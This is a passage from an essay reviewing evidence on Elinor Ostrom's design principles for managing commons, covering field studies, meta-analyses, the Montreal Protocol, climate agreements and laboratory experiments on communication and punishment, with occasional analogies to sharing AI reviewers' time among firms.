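The villagers understood what was happening, but a new net paid its owner even when it mostly took turns away from others, because a new road and an ice factory had helped raise the price of fish fourfold between 1938 and 1941. The 1933 law capped the number of nets, but officials did not enforce the cap. The fishers petitioned four times before an official agreed, in 1946, to a limit of 77 nets, and only seven more appeared over the next two decades. Then a local entrepreneur went to his member of parliament, a rival faction leader found another political patron, and between them they added 24 nets. The other fishers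 twice restarted the sequence at net 1 just before the new nets' turn. When they tried a third time, a fight broke out, and police stayed for weeks to ensure the new nets got their turns.

A fair queue for reviewers' time would have the same weakness if nobody could limit how many people joined or how much they submitted.

### Ninety-one later studies

Because fourteen entries rated by one author are a small basis for a general claim, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. Two coders scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), keeping the lower score when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so theoretical argument, rather than fieldwork, accounted for much of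 the criticism. Thirty-one studies that contained evidence about the principles without mentioning them averaged 3.97, against 3.60 for the rest, so the support is unlikely to have come mainly from researchers who were looking for the principles.

Cox and colleagues then coded 77 individual cases. They recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term or had clearly failed, and whether each principle was present or absent, leaving a blank where the original author said nothing or was unclear. They split three of the principles in two because each contained two separate claims, and a community could meet one without the other. A community can know who its members are without knowing where its fishing ground ends. Its rules can suit the local climate but still let some people take far more than they contribute, and it can have guards who don't answer to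 its members.

A case supports a principle if the community succeeded with it or failed without it. The last column gives the ratio of supporting to opposing cases.

| Principle or part | Present in successes | Present in failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors answer to the users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
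| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| Collective choice | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| Nested institutions | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

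The principle that monitors should be accountable had the most support. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal, both with hired guards. In Jylachitti, the households that used the forest paid and supervised the guards. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid them, the users had no part in supervision, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. For AI oversight, this raises the question of who pays an outside evaluator and who can dismiss one. However, only nine of the failed cases included any information on whether monitors were accountable, so a few more cases could change the ratio considerably.

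Nesting had the least support, and its link with success was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. It also came last in an earlier version of the review, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), which covered 112 studies. The order in the middle of the table is less certain. In the earlier version, 44 cases supported conflict resolution and only 2 went against it, the best ratio of any principle, but a year later the count was 32 to 10.

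After the analysis, Cox and colleagues recommended a revised list of principles. It keeps the splits in the first two principles but divides monitoring differently, into monitoring the users and monitoring the resource. A community that counts every boat but never checks the fish stock may enforce a limit that is too high.

### How the principles combine

Testing the principles one at a time cannot show whether they depend on each other. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases: 25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries. They also tightened the definition of success to require that a community had avoided serious conflict and distrust as well as damage to its resource.

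Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles and parts of principles, while unsuccessful cases had 4.3. Among cases with fewer than six, 30 per cent of irrigation systems, 20 per cent of forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. Baggio and colleagues write that every case with ten or eleven succeeded, but their table shows success rates of 86 per cent for irrigation systems and 83 per cent for forests with more than nine.

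Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis to find out which combinations of principles mattered. This method lists which conditions are present or absent in each case, then searches for the shortest combinations that always accompany an outcome. No single principle was enough for success. Rules that fit local conditions and benefits that match contributions occurred together in most successes and rarely in failures, whatever the resource. Adding graduated sanctions made success more likely. Cox and colleagues had found only moderate support for sanctions on their own, so penalties may work mainly where people already think the rules are fair. Coding differences could also account for some of the discrepancy, since the two teams coded the same case reports differently often enough that Baggio and colleagues called for better coding guidelines.

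Other principles mattered more for some resources than for others. Monitoring was more important in irrigation, where a farmer short of water can look upstream to see who has taken it. Monitoring is difficult for fish that roam the open sea, and a clear rule about who may fish mattered more there. By the same reasoning, organisations that cannot see how heavily others use a shared reviewer may have to rely more on deciding who can submit work. This is an extrapolation, since neither team studied anything like a pool of reviewers.

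The successful combinations of principles are uncertain because only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information. Of the 20 fisheries cases, 12 lacked information on graduated sanctions and 13 on whether monitors were accountable. Baggio and colleagues reran the analysis twice, counting all principles with missing data first as absent and then as present, and the successful combinations changed. The broad result that successful communities have many of the principles at once is much more reliable than any particular combination.

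The field studies also reveal little about individual motives. Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, looked for research that measured what makes individuals cooperate. Of the 135 papers they included, 102 were experiments, while research on real commons mostly studies communities as a whole. Fieldwork can therefore show that lasting commons tend to have accountable guards, but it seldom measures whether a villager obeyed the rules because of the guard, out of habit or for fear of gossip.

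### Survivors, causes and power

Ostrom stated that she had chosen her long-lasting cases because they had endured. A list of what survivors share can mislead, because failures may share it too. For example, clear boundaries around the resource were present in 22 of the 26 successes for which Cox and colleagues had information, but also in 9 of the 16 failures. Ostrom's own failed cases and the later reviews answer much of this objection, but they cover communities that had some institution to describe. Groups that never organised leave much less to write about, so these studies cannot be used to estimate how often people who face such a dilemma organise in the first place. Most users of AI reviewers have not yet organised.

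Success might also lead communities to create institutions. Cox and colleagues report that Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre compared 95 community-managed forests in India and found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, because villagers had hired them when the forest was already deteriorating. Reverse causation made a useful institution look harmful there, but it could also make a useless one look helpful, since a community with a productive resource can more easily pay for courts and meetings. Trust could also cause both the success and the institutions. Ingvild Harkes studied Indonesian fisheries and concluded that trust, legitimacy and transparency were the "real 'glue'", and that the principles explained only part of the success.

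The Californian basins ease this worry somewhat, because the same places did better after the pumpers changed their institutions. But they do not show which of the six added principles caused the improvement. According to SESMAD's *CBNRM design principles*, an entry on community-based natural resource management in a database of social and ecological research, nobody has combined the principles into one causal account, and it is probably as accurate to treat them as several partly independent theories. Rival companies that could meet only three of the principles would gain something if the principles work separately, but might gain almost nothing if they work only in combination, as Baggio and colleagues argue.

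In 2002, Agrawal also objected that researchers on the commons had concentrated on a community's internal rules and neglected outside forces such as markets. Cox and colleagues cite the economist Pranab Bardhan, who studied 48 irrigation communities in south India and found less cooperation where links to towns and markets were stronger. Other critics pointed to power inside the community. A village assembly can formally satisfy the principle of collective choice while a few landowners or officials decide everything, and researchers who measure only the state of the forest will count this as a success.

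Cox and colleagues accepted that the principles are incomplete but replied that this does not cancel the evidence for them. They proposed reading the principles as making success more likely without guaranteeing it. The reply is fair as a claim about the average association between the principles and success. It is less reassuring to anyone who wants to apply the principles where market pressure is strong, as it is in AI, because the evidence comes partly from places where that pressure was weak. Baggio and colleagues used a stricter definition of success, which partly answers the point about power because open conflict or distrust counts against a case, but a commons where some members quietly dominate others could still count as a success.

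Local rules also need the state to at least leave them alone. When the government of Nepal nationalised the country's forests, villagers who had limited their own use began to strip them because they believed they had lost control. The government reversed the policy in 1978, with encouraging results. Ostrom rated the irrigators of Alicante as robust even though the authorities had suspended their right to govern themselves from 1739 to 1840 and again from 1930 to 1950, so recognition need not be continuous. It is also not sufficient, since users had a recognised right to organise in 13 of the 20 failures in the later review.

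California's state agencies supplied the pumpers with geological data and paid part of the cost of the studies, a court made the settlement binding, and the legislature allowed new water districts. Ostrom strongly doubted that the pumpers could have succeeded without this help. Summarising fieldwork from around the world, Ostrom (1999) later reported that local groups had built working institutions, sometimes by themselves and sometimes with help from outside authorities. "Self-governance" therefore covers arrangements in which public bodies pay for information and enforce agreements that the users have made.

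### Conditions that the communities share

The lasting commons also share features that are not among the eight principles. If these features made cooperation easy, they may explain some of the success attributed to the principles. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Baggio and colleagues tried to separate the two effects statistically, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

A small number of users is the condition for success that people mention most often, but it is perhaps the least well supported. All the communities Ostrom compared lay within one country and had at most about 15,000 users, which is small compared with a national industry. Yet two of the Spanish irrigation systems had more than 13,000 farmers each, while the Mawelle fishery failed with just over 200 fishers. The large systems were made up of small groups of neighbours on the same canal, which joined to form larger groups.

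Similar interests may matter more than the number of users. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about 100 fishers who used the same equipment and expected to stay for years agreed to rotate the fishing sites. At Bodrum, 400 kilometres to the west, about 400 fishers were divided into six groups, among them small-boat owners, trawler operators and charter captains who fished to feed their passengers. Almost any limit would have favoured one group's equipment over another's. Bodrum's total catch stayed about the same while the catch for a given effort fell sharply, and the cooperative that had tried to mediate was gone by 1983. Alanya's success was also fragile, because its rules did not keep newcomers out.

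Membership in the lasting communities was stable, and people expected their children to inherit the land. A farmer who cheated would meet the same neighbours for the rest of his life, and a canal he helped build would serve his grandchildren. The users also depended heavily on the resource. People who can earn their living elsewhere lose less when the resource declines, so they have less reason to accept limits. Ostrom tentatively ranked the factors that help people agree on new rules, and she placed small group size below a long time horizon and a shared belief that inaction will be harmful.

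Users also did better when they could see the state of the resource. Herders who milk their animals notice within days when a pasture is failing, whereas those who raise animals for meat may learn of it much later or not at all. Groundwater is even harder to observe, and the Californian pumpers needed professional surveys before they could agree on how bad the problem was. The errors that tired reviewers miss are hard to see in the same way.

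The last shared condition is slow change in the number of users, their equipment and the value of what they took. The communities still faced uncertainty, such as widely varying rainfall in the Alps and eastern Spain, but their rules allowed for it. At Mawelle the number of nets roughly doubled between 1933 and 1945, and the villagers had to wait until 1946 for an official to agree to a limit. If demand on reviewers doubled every four months, as in the earlier example, the people who use them would have to notice the damage, agree on a rule and get it enforced in a small fraction of the time the villagers had.

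## Evidence from regional and global commons

### Obstacles beyond the village

In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues asked whether lessons from villages could help people govern the oceans, biodiversity and the climate. They found the local record encouraging but named six reasons why it might not transfer. A global resource has billions of users, which makes it harder to agree on rules and enforce them. Those users differ in culture and wealth, so they have fewer interests in common. Global resources also affect one another, so a decision about forests affects the climate. Change keeps accelerating, so old lessons go out of date. Treaties bind only the governments that consent to them, so a government can hold out for special privileges. Finally, people have only one globe to experiment on.

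A proposal that needs every government's consent can easily fail even when each government is very likely to accept it. If 190 governments each independently have a 98 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all of them will accept it only about 2 per cent of the time, whereas a majority vote would almost certainly pass it. A treaty can take effect without the governments that refuse, but they may then benefit from everyone else's restraint.

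Because there is only one globe, a global commons lacks a safeguard that local commons have. Ostrom and her co-authors point out that when many groups try their own rules, each is still as likely to make a mistake, but a disaster everywhere at once is much less likely. Suppose ten lakes each have an independent one-in-five chance of ruin. The chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million, but it rises to one in five if a single rule governs them all and has the same chance of being wrong.

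A large commons does not always fail, however. The grasslands of northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia form one ecological zone, and Ostrom and colleagues compare how it fared in the three countries. Mongolia let herders keep their group ownership and move their animals between distant seasonal pastures. Russia and China settled herders in state collectives, and China later divided the pasture among households. About three-quarters of the Russian pasture had deteriorated, compared with more than a third of the Chinese and about a tenth of the Mongolian. In this case, Hardin's two remedies, state control and private property, were associated with worse results than the group ownership he expected to fail, though three countries are a small sample and differ in other ways too.

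According to *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, the choice facing each user has basically the same structure at both scales, which is a theoretical reason to expect some transfer between them. Governments and villagers therefore face similar temptations, but the shared structure does not give governments the means that villagers have of dealing with them.

### Fisheries with and without their fishers

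In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) examined how to govern commons that lack the conditions found in villages. They listed five conditions that help governance: resource use is easy to monitor, rates of change are moderate, people often meet face to face, outsiders are easy to exclude, and users support enforcement. Few places have all five, so people must create the missing conditions or find ways to manage without them.

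Two fisheries on the coast of Maine show how much users' support for the rules can matter. Lobster fishers' own formal and informal institutions strongly influenced the state's rules, and compliance was very high. The rules for cod and related fish were top-down and relied on models the fishers did not believe. Compliance was lower, and the stock declined. Dietz and his co-authors think the lobster rules probably prevented a collapse, but do not credit those rules with the sharp rise in catches after 1986.

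The Canadian government had far more power than any village and still lost its northern cod. In 1977, after the stock nearly collapsed, it claimed exclusive control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast. Government scientists estimated during the 1980s that the stock was recovering, so officials set generous catch limits, licensed many more fishers and subsidised new boats. But the scientists had treated several distinct populations as one and calibrated their estimates against catches far offshore. Inshore fishers doubted the estimates because they were catching smaller and smaller fish, but officials ignored them. The stock collapsed, and the government had to stop the fishing altogether. Canada had a boundary, legal authority and expert monitoring, but its scientists were not accountable to the fishers, who could see that the estimates were wrong.

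For larger scales, Dietz and colleagues recommend three strategies. The first is analytic deliberation, in which scientists, users and the interested public examine the evidence together before anyone settles the rules. In 1994, for example, American negotiators who disagreed about the by-products of disinfecting drinking water adopted an interim rule, agreed to collect more data, and committed to reconsidering the rule in light of that data. The second strategy is to nest institutions in layers, with some deliberate overlap between them. The third is to combine markets, government regulation and community rules, because people who learn to evade one kind of rule may have more trouble evading several. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested Ostrom's principles less thoroughly at these scales than in local commons.

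Markets for emissions permits have had mixed results. A government caps total emissions, gives each firm permits for a share of the total, and lets firms trade them. Such schemes worked well in the United States for sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, and for lead. Others did less well, and Dietz and his co-authors relate the difference to how predictable the flows were, how many firms the government regulated, how much those firms differed, and how clearly it defined the permits.

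Capping the total catch without dividing it into shares creates its own problems. In the north Pacific halibut fishery, catch limits protected the fish for decades, but anyone could join the race to catch them. Ostrom and colleagues report that this competition wasted money, endangered crews and lowered the quality of the fish.

### Stern's revised principles

In *Design principles for global commons*, the social scientist Paul Stern (2011) asked which of Ostrom's eight principles would work at global scale. He began with the differences between local and global commons. One that affects nearly everything else is who bears the harm. Overgrazing at Törbel harmed the villagers themselves, so the people tempted to overuse the alp also had a collective interest in saving it. The main users of a global resource often harm people on other continents or in later generations instead. Many do not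 notice the damage they cause, because it is a by-product of travelling or heating a house. They also cannot learn by trial and error, because carbon dioxide goes on affecting the climate for at least a thousand years.

Stern drops one principle, clear boundaries, as meaningless for something like the atmosphere. He is unsure whether the principle that rules should fit local conditions applies to the whole planet, which has too many conditions to list, but he suggests that it can still guide policy. For example, the effects of carbon dioxide are irreversible on a human timescale, so a 40-year budget for total emissions fits the problem better than a target for a single future year.

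Stern keeps the other six principles but rewrites several. Collective choice by "most users" would mean most of humanity, so he asks for meaningful participation by the range of people who have an interest in the resource or suffer from its decline. Monitors must be accountable to the people affected and independent of the major users, who know most about their own conduct but have reason to underreport it. This is hard to arrange when the monitors depend on those users for money or data. The parties may live under different legal systems or in different centuries, but graduated sanctions and low-cost conflict resolution remain as important as before.

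Stern changes the principles about authority most. Ostrom asked higher authorities to leave local users free to make rules. Stern warns that at global scale this can be counterproductive, since a local government or company may use its freedom to shift costs onto others. He would restrict local autonomy in some matters and support it in others with delegated powers, knowledge and money. He also adds four principles: invest in science, combine scientific analysis with broad deliberation, plan for institutions to change, and use several types of institution together.

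Stern applies Ostrom's principles to the risks of emerging technologies, where people share a hazard rather than a resource. He concludes that the principles have "considerable external validity" but need changes, and that self-governing non-governmental institutions belong alongside treaties, national regulation and price incentives. *Generic Lessons about Risks*, a research proposal on technologies that the public associates with danger, gives a reason to change the principles: the organisations that produce breakthroughs seem more innovative and flexible than those responsible for anticipating the consequences. AI oversight involves both a shared resource (reviewers' time) and a shared hazard (the errors reviewers miss).

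Stern's list has weaker support than Ostrom's. Ostrom derived hers from cases of success and failure, but Stern notes that global commons provide few successes to compare. His additions are reasoned proposals, with few cases to test them on.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known success is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, destroy it. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them. Dietz and colleagues report that before the treaty, the concentration of the three main CFCs in the air was rising faster than that of carbon dioxide. The rise had slowed by the early 1990s and had apparently stopped by 2003. In *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* (2024), Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and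 colleagues credit the treaty with preventing millions of cases of skin cancer, cataracts and other illness.

The treaty meets most of Ostrom's principles, though often by different means from a village's.

| Principle | In the Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Nobody can fence off the ozone layer, but trade rules separate members from outsiders |
| Rules that fit | Developing countries with low consumption have later deadlines |
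| Collective choice | Governments vote on the rules, while citizens and firms take part only indirectly |
| Monitoring | Governments report production and trade, and scientists sample the air |
| Graduated sanctions | Members can respond with help, then cautions, then suspension of privileges |
| Conflict resolution | A committee of ten governments seeks an amicable solution when a member fails to comply |
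| Right to organise | No higher authority exists that could overrule the governments |
| Nested institutions | Each government regulates its own producers and importers |

Billions of people used CFCs, but a few chemical companies made most of the supply. The American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could therefore control production and trade without watching every refrigerator owner.

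Trade measures gave governments a reason to join. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and later exports to them and imports of some products containing CFCs. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that such penalties turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose that a country saves 2 units by staying outside, and that losing the restricted trade with all other countries would cost it 5. If a share x of that trade is with members, staying outside costs 5x, so the country does better by joining only when x is above 0.4.

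A game of that kind can still end with no one joining. To prevent this, the protocol took effect only after at least eleven members, representing two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. If members had about the same share of trade, an outsider in the example would lose 3.3 units by staying out and save 2. The threshold also spared early members the risk of restricting themselves while most of the world did not.

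Penalties would have been harder to justify for countries that had contributed little to the damage and could not easily afford substitutes. The protocol gave these countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members added a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the agreed extra costs of compliance. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues identify equity as one of three principles behind the treaty's success, along with flexibility and accountability.

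The flexibility mattered because the original limits were too weak. They would have only halved CFC consumption by the end of the century. Expert panels review the science and technology at least every four years, and in 1990 the members agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting can tighten the limits on substances the treaty already covers. The new limits bind all members, including those who voted against them. New substances still require an amendment that each country must ratify. The protocol thus partly avoided the requirement of unanimous consent that worried Ostrom and her co-authors.

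Monitoring depended heavily on governments' own reports, which Stern distrusts. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at the American agency NOAA, and his co-authors reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other scientists traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen again. Air samples exposed cheating that the official figures had missed, because the gas enters the same atmosphere wherever it is released. Even so, the violation went on for about six years before the scientists published their finding.

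Ozone may have been an easy case. Substitutes for CFCs became available at moderate cost, and some CFC producers could profit from selling the substitutes. The American government also estimated in the 1980s that the health benefits to its own citizens would far exceed the cost of controls. A country in that position gains from restraint even if others do little, so it faces at most a weak social dilemma. The Montreal Protocol shows that a global arrangement can attract almost every country and adapt its rules over decades, but not that the same institutions would hold if compliance threatened a major industry's survival.

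### Climate agreements and Ostrom's alternative

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in 1997, set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were well above its target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments choose their own targets, report on them and submit new ones every five years, but face no penalty for missing them. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose from about 341 parts per million in 1982 to more than 420 in 2024.

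Ostrom thought people should act on climate change without waiting for a better treaty. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, which she wrote for the World Bank in 2009, argues that a single global policy is unlikely to create the trust on which compliance depends. It also notes that cutting emissions has local benefits. A household that insulates its roof pays less for heating, and a city with less traffic has cleaner air. Households, cities, regions and countries can therefore begin separately, watch what others do and copy what works. With many trials under way at once, cities could compare their transport policies, for example, which would restore some of the learning that seems impossible with only one global atmosphere.

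A recent simulation gives Ostrom's idea some support. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* represents climate policy as a game in which groups must contribute enough to avoid a possible collective disaster. Members can set up a local institution if enough of them agree, and they vote on whether it will reward contributors or punish free-riders. These elected institutions produced more cooperation than earlier designs, especially when the risk of disaster was low. However, the simulated players cannot escape a local rule by moving across a border, as a company might move a factory.

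The strongest argument against relying on polycentric action is that the local benefits are real but run out too early. Suppose a city can cut its emissions in steps that cost 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each step is worth 3 to the city and 50 to the whole world. The city gains nothing by going beyond the third step, while the world would gain from every step up to the fiftieth. If ten thousand cities reason the same way, they all stop at three. They may learn from each other and make each step cheaper, but the original dilemma remains for every step that costs a city more than it gains.

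Strict local rules can also move emissions elsewhere. If a city's rules drive a steel mill abroad, the city's record improves, but total emissions may not fall. Emissions accounts can hide this because, as Stern notes, a country's responsibility looks very different depending on whether one counts the fuel it burns or the fuel burned anywhere to make what it consumes. Ostrom listed this leakage among the problems of a polycentric system, along with free-riding and inconsistent policies. She answered that global policies have such problems too, and that delay also does harm.

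That is a good argument for starting locally, but a weak one for expecting local efforts to be enough. The steady rise in carbon dioxide shows that neither the treaties nor the scattered efforts have yet done for the climate what the Montreal Protocol did for ozone. It does not refute Ostrom, since nobody knows how much faster carbon dioxide would have risen without local action.

Private standards face a similar limit. Stern cites work by Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski on companies that follow costly environmental rules to protect their reputations with customers and competitors. Concern for reputation can influence even multinational firms that no single government controls. However, Dietz and colleagues found that the success of voluntary schemes appears to depend on whether volunteers gain an advantage over laggards and whether other measures push firms to comply.

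### What took the place of village conditions

The ozone treaty and the climate agreements all include scientific assessment, national reporting and aid to poorer countries, so these features cannot by themselves explain why the ozone treaty did better. The clearest differences are that a few companies controlled the supply of CFCs, countries outside the treaty lost valuable trade, and substitutes were affordable. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from almost every economic activity. Stern observes that parts of the American coal and oil industries helped generate opposition to climate science to block limits. We cannot judge from one success and one disappointment how much each difference mattered, and the three may have depended on each other. For example, a trade ban is easier to accept when members can buy a substitute.

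The comparison suggests substitutes for the conditions that help a village manage a commons. Controlling a few suppliers reduces the number of parties to monitor. Withholding something valuable from those outside the agreement partly replaces a physical boundary. Measurement that does not rely on users' own reports can replace monitoring by neighbours, but only where hidden conduct leaves a trace that outsiders can detect. Payments give poorer members a reason to accept rules that mostly benefit others, and revision by majority vote lets members correct a weak first agreement without starting again.

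Global reach does not always prevent learning either. In a 2021 article excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*, David Rozas and co-authors drop difficulty in learning from Stern's list of difficulties when they discuss online communities such as Wikipedia and large free-software projects. These communities have very many participants around the world, yet they develop ways to learn from experience and spread good practices. Unlike the extinction of a species, a bad rule on Wikipedia can be reversed.

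None of these substitutes solves the problem of speed. Scientists first warned about CFCs in 1974, governments signed the protocol thirteen years later, and developing countries had until 2010 to end most of their use. Members had time to strengthen weak rules because the chemistry of CFCs stayed the same.

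## Experiments with people and with AI agents

### Talk and fines in a laboratory commons

Villages and treaties usually combine meetings, monitoring and penalties, so it is hard to tell from fieldwork what each one contributes. In a laboratory, researchers can give people a shared resource and add one institution at a time. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine each other, and groups that could do both. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who thought promises were only words unless force backed them.

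In the main version of the game, eight students each received 25 tokens a round. A token in a private account paid 5 cents. Tokens in a shared account earned the group 23X − 0.25X² cents, where X was the total number of tokens in it, and this money was divided according to how many tokens each player had put in. The return per token falls as X rises, just as each boat catches less when more boats go out. The group earns the most when X is 36. If all eight players think only of their own earnings, they settle at 8 tokens each. X is then 64, and the group gets only 40 per cent of the extra money it could have earned by using the shared account.

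The table gives the average percentage of this extra money that groups captured.

| What the players could do | Captured | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | – |
| Talk once | 55 | – |
| Talk before every round | 73 | – |
| Fine each other without talking | 37 | 9 |
| Talk once, with fines that the experimenters imposed | 85 | 67 |
| Talk once and choose to have fines | 93 | 90 |

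Groups that could do neither did even worse than the selfish calculation predicts. A single conversation more than doubled what groups captured, although in theory talk should not have helped. Promises were not binding, and players who could only talk saw the group's total after each round, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. Talk comes closest to isolating Ostrom's third principle, collective choice, because the players used it to work out how much each should put in. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, cites this effect of "cheap talk" as evidence against the predictions of game theory.

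The games with fines alone test monitoring and sanctions, because each player could see what the others had done and pay a fee to fine any of them. Players fined each other readily and took less from the shared account, but they lost more in fees and fines than they gained from the restraint. Groups that talked and then adopted their own fines did best and seldom had to use them. Some of that success may come from the kind of group that votes for fines rather than from the fines themselves. Groups that talked but rejected fines captured 56 per cent, and their members broke the agreement 42 per cent of the time.

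*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later experiment with a more realistic resource. Players at Arizona State University steered avatars around a computer screen to collect tokens. They again paid to punish each other, but punishment raised the group's harvest only if players could also talk.

Researchers disagree about why talk works. Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five possible explanations. Talk may create a group identity, help people understand the game, show them who is likely to cooperate, let them exchange promises, or establish norms. If it works mainly by helping people understand a problem they share, it could help executives of rival companies as much as students, but if it works because eight people in a room begin to feel like a team, it will probably help the executives less.

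### Punishment among strangers

Players in the shared-account game met the same people every round, so a player who fined someone could recover the expense in later rounds. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, removed that motive by putting 240 students in groups of four and reshuffling the groups after each round so that no two students met twice. Each student received 20 units a round. Every unit a student put into a common project returned 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 units and the group as a whole gained 0.6. In one version of the game, students saw what the others had contributed and could then pay 1 unit to take 3 away from any of them.

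When students could not punish each other, contributions fell until 59 per cent gave nothing in the last round. When they could, 39 per cent gave everything in the last round and 78 per cent gave at least 15 of their 20 units. About 84 per cent of students punished somebody at least once, although they could not gain from it. They punished low contributors more heavily the further they fell below the group's average, which resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions, though no rule required it. The experiment isolates sanctions by the users themselves under perfect monitoring. It also helps answer Ostrom's question of why anyone bothers to police their neighbours, because it shows that many people will pay to punish a free-rider.

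People may also punish the wrong person. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, but kept each group together for ten rounds. When students could punish each other, those in Boston contributed an average of 18 units out of 20, and those in Athens fewer than 6. People punished free-riders everywhere, but in some cities they also punished members who had contributed as much as they had or more, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishments. Where this was common, the threat of punishment did little to increase cooperation. Such punishment was more common in societies where surveys found weaker norms of civic cooperation and less confidence in the rule of law, though 16 cities are a small sample for this comparison.

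The players in these games could punish each other but had agreed on no rule about when to do so, and they could not explain themselves or appeal. Ostrom's sixth principle, low-cost conflict resolution, and her requirement that monitors answer to the users are meant to fill these gaps. Herrmann and his co-authors did not test a version with a court, so the experiment shows a danger that these principles might prevent, but not whether they would. In a scheme to protect AI reviewers, the equivalent of a generous contributor is a firm that checks its own work carefully and reports rivals that don't, and it would need protection from retaliation.

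Most people seem to want sanctions once they have tried them. Pedrazzini and colleagues describe an experiment by Özgür Gürerk and co-authors in which players could choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Cooperation and earnings were higher in the group with sanctions, and almost everyone eventually moved to it. Pedrazzini and colleagues also report that about a third of players in social dilemma experiments are consistently selfish, while about half are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Because conditional cooperators tend to give slightly less than the people they are matching, cooperation declines over time even in groups where they are the majority. This fits Levi's account of taxpayers who comply until they feel like suckers.

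### A danger point that nobody can locate

Some shared resources collapse past a certain point. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether groups can avoid such a point when they don't know exactly where it is. Groups of ten students bought chips for a common fund. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid each student in the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

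The experiment had 400 players and four versions, with ten groups playing each version. In the first version, players knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. In another, they knew the threshold, but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. Of the 20 groups in these two versions, 18 avoided the catastrophe, and each of the two failures happened because one player broke a pledge. In the remaining versions, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel chose it after everyone had paid. None of these 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance, and the average purchase was below 80.

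Uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the others are buying 135. A player who buys 14 chips instead of 15 saves 95 cents (the last chip's €1 price less the 5 cents it would have paid him) but loses €15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the group is on course to buy 200. Buying one chip fewer raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs the player 15 cents on average. He still saves 95 cents, so he doesn't buy the chip, even though it would have been worth €2 to the ten players together and cost only €1.

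Not knowing the threshold also changed how players used communication. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged. When they didn't, they proposed higher targets than the other groups had, but about four in five then contributed less than they had pledged. This qualifies the finding that communication helps people cooperate, although exchanging two numbers through a computer is much more limited than the face-to-face discussion in Ostrom's experiments.

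In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above it, and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around that level. With the payoffs of the first experiment, the dividing line should be a range of possible thresholds just under 16 chips wide, because holding back a chip then costs a player as much as it saves. Halving the original range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore achieve little. Still, groups that face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups that face only gradual damage, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

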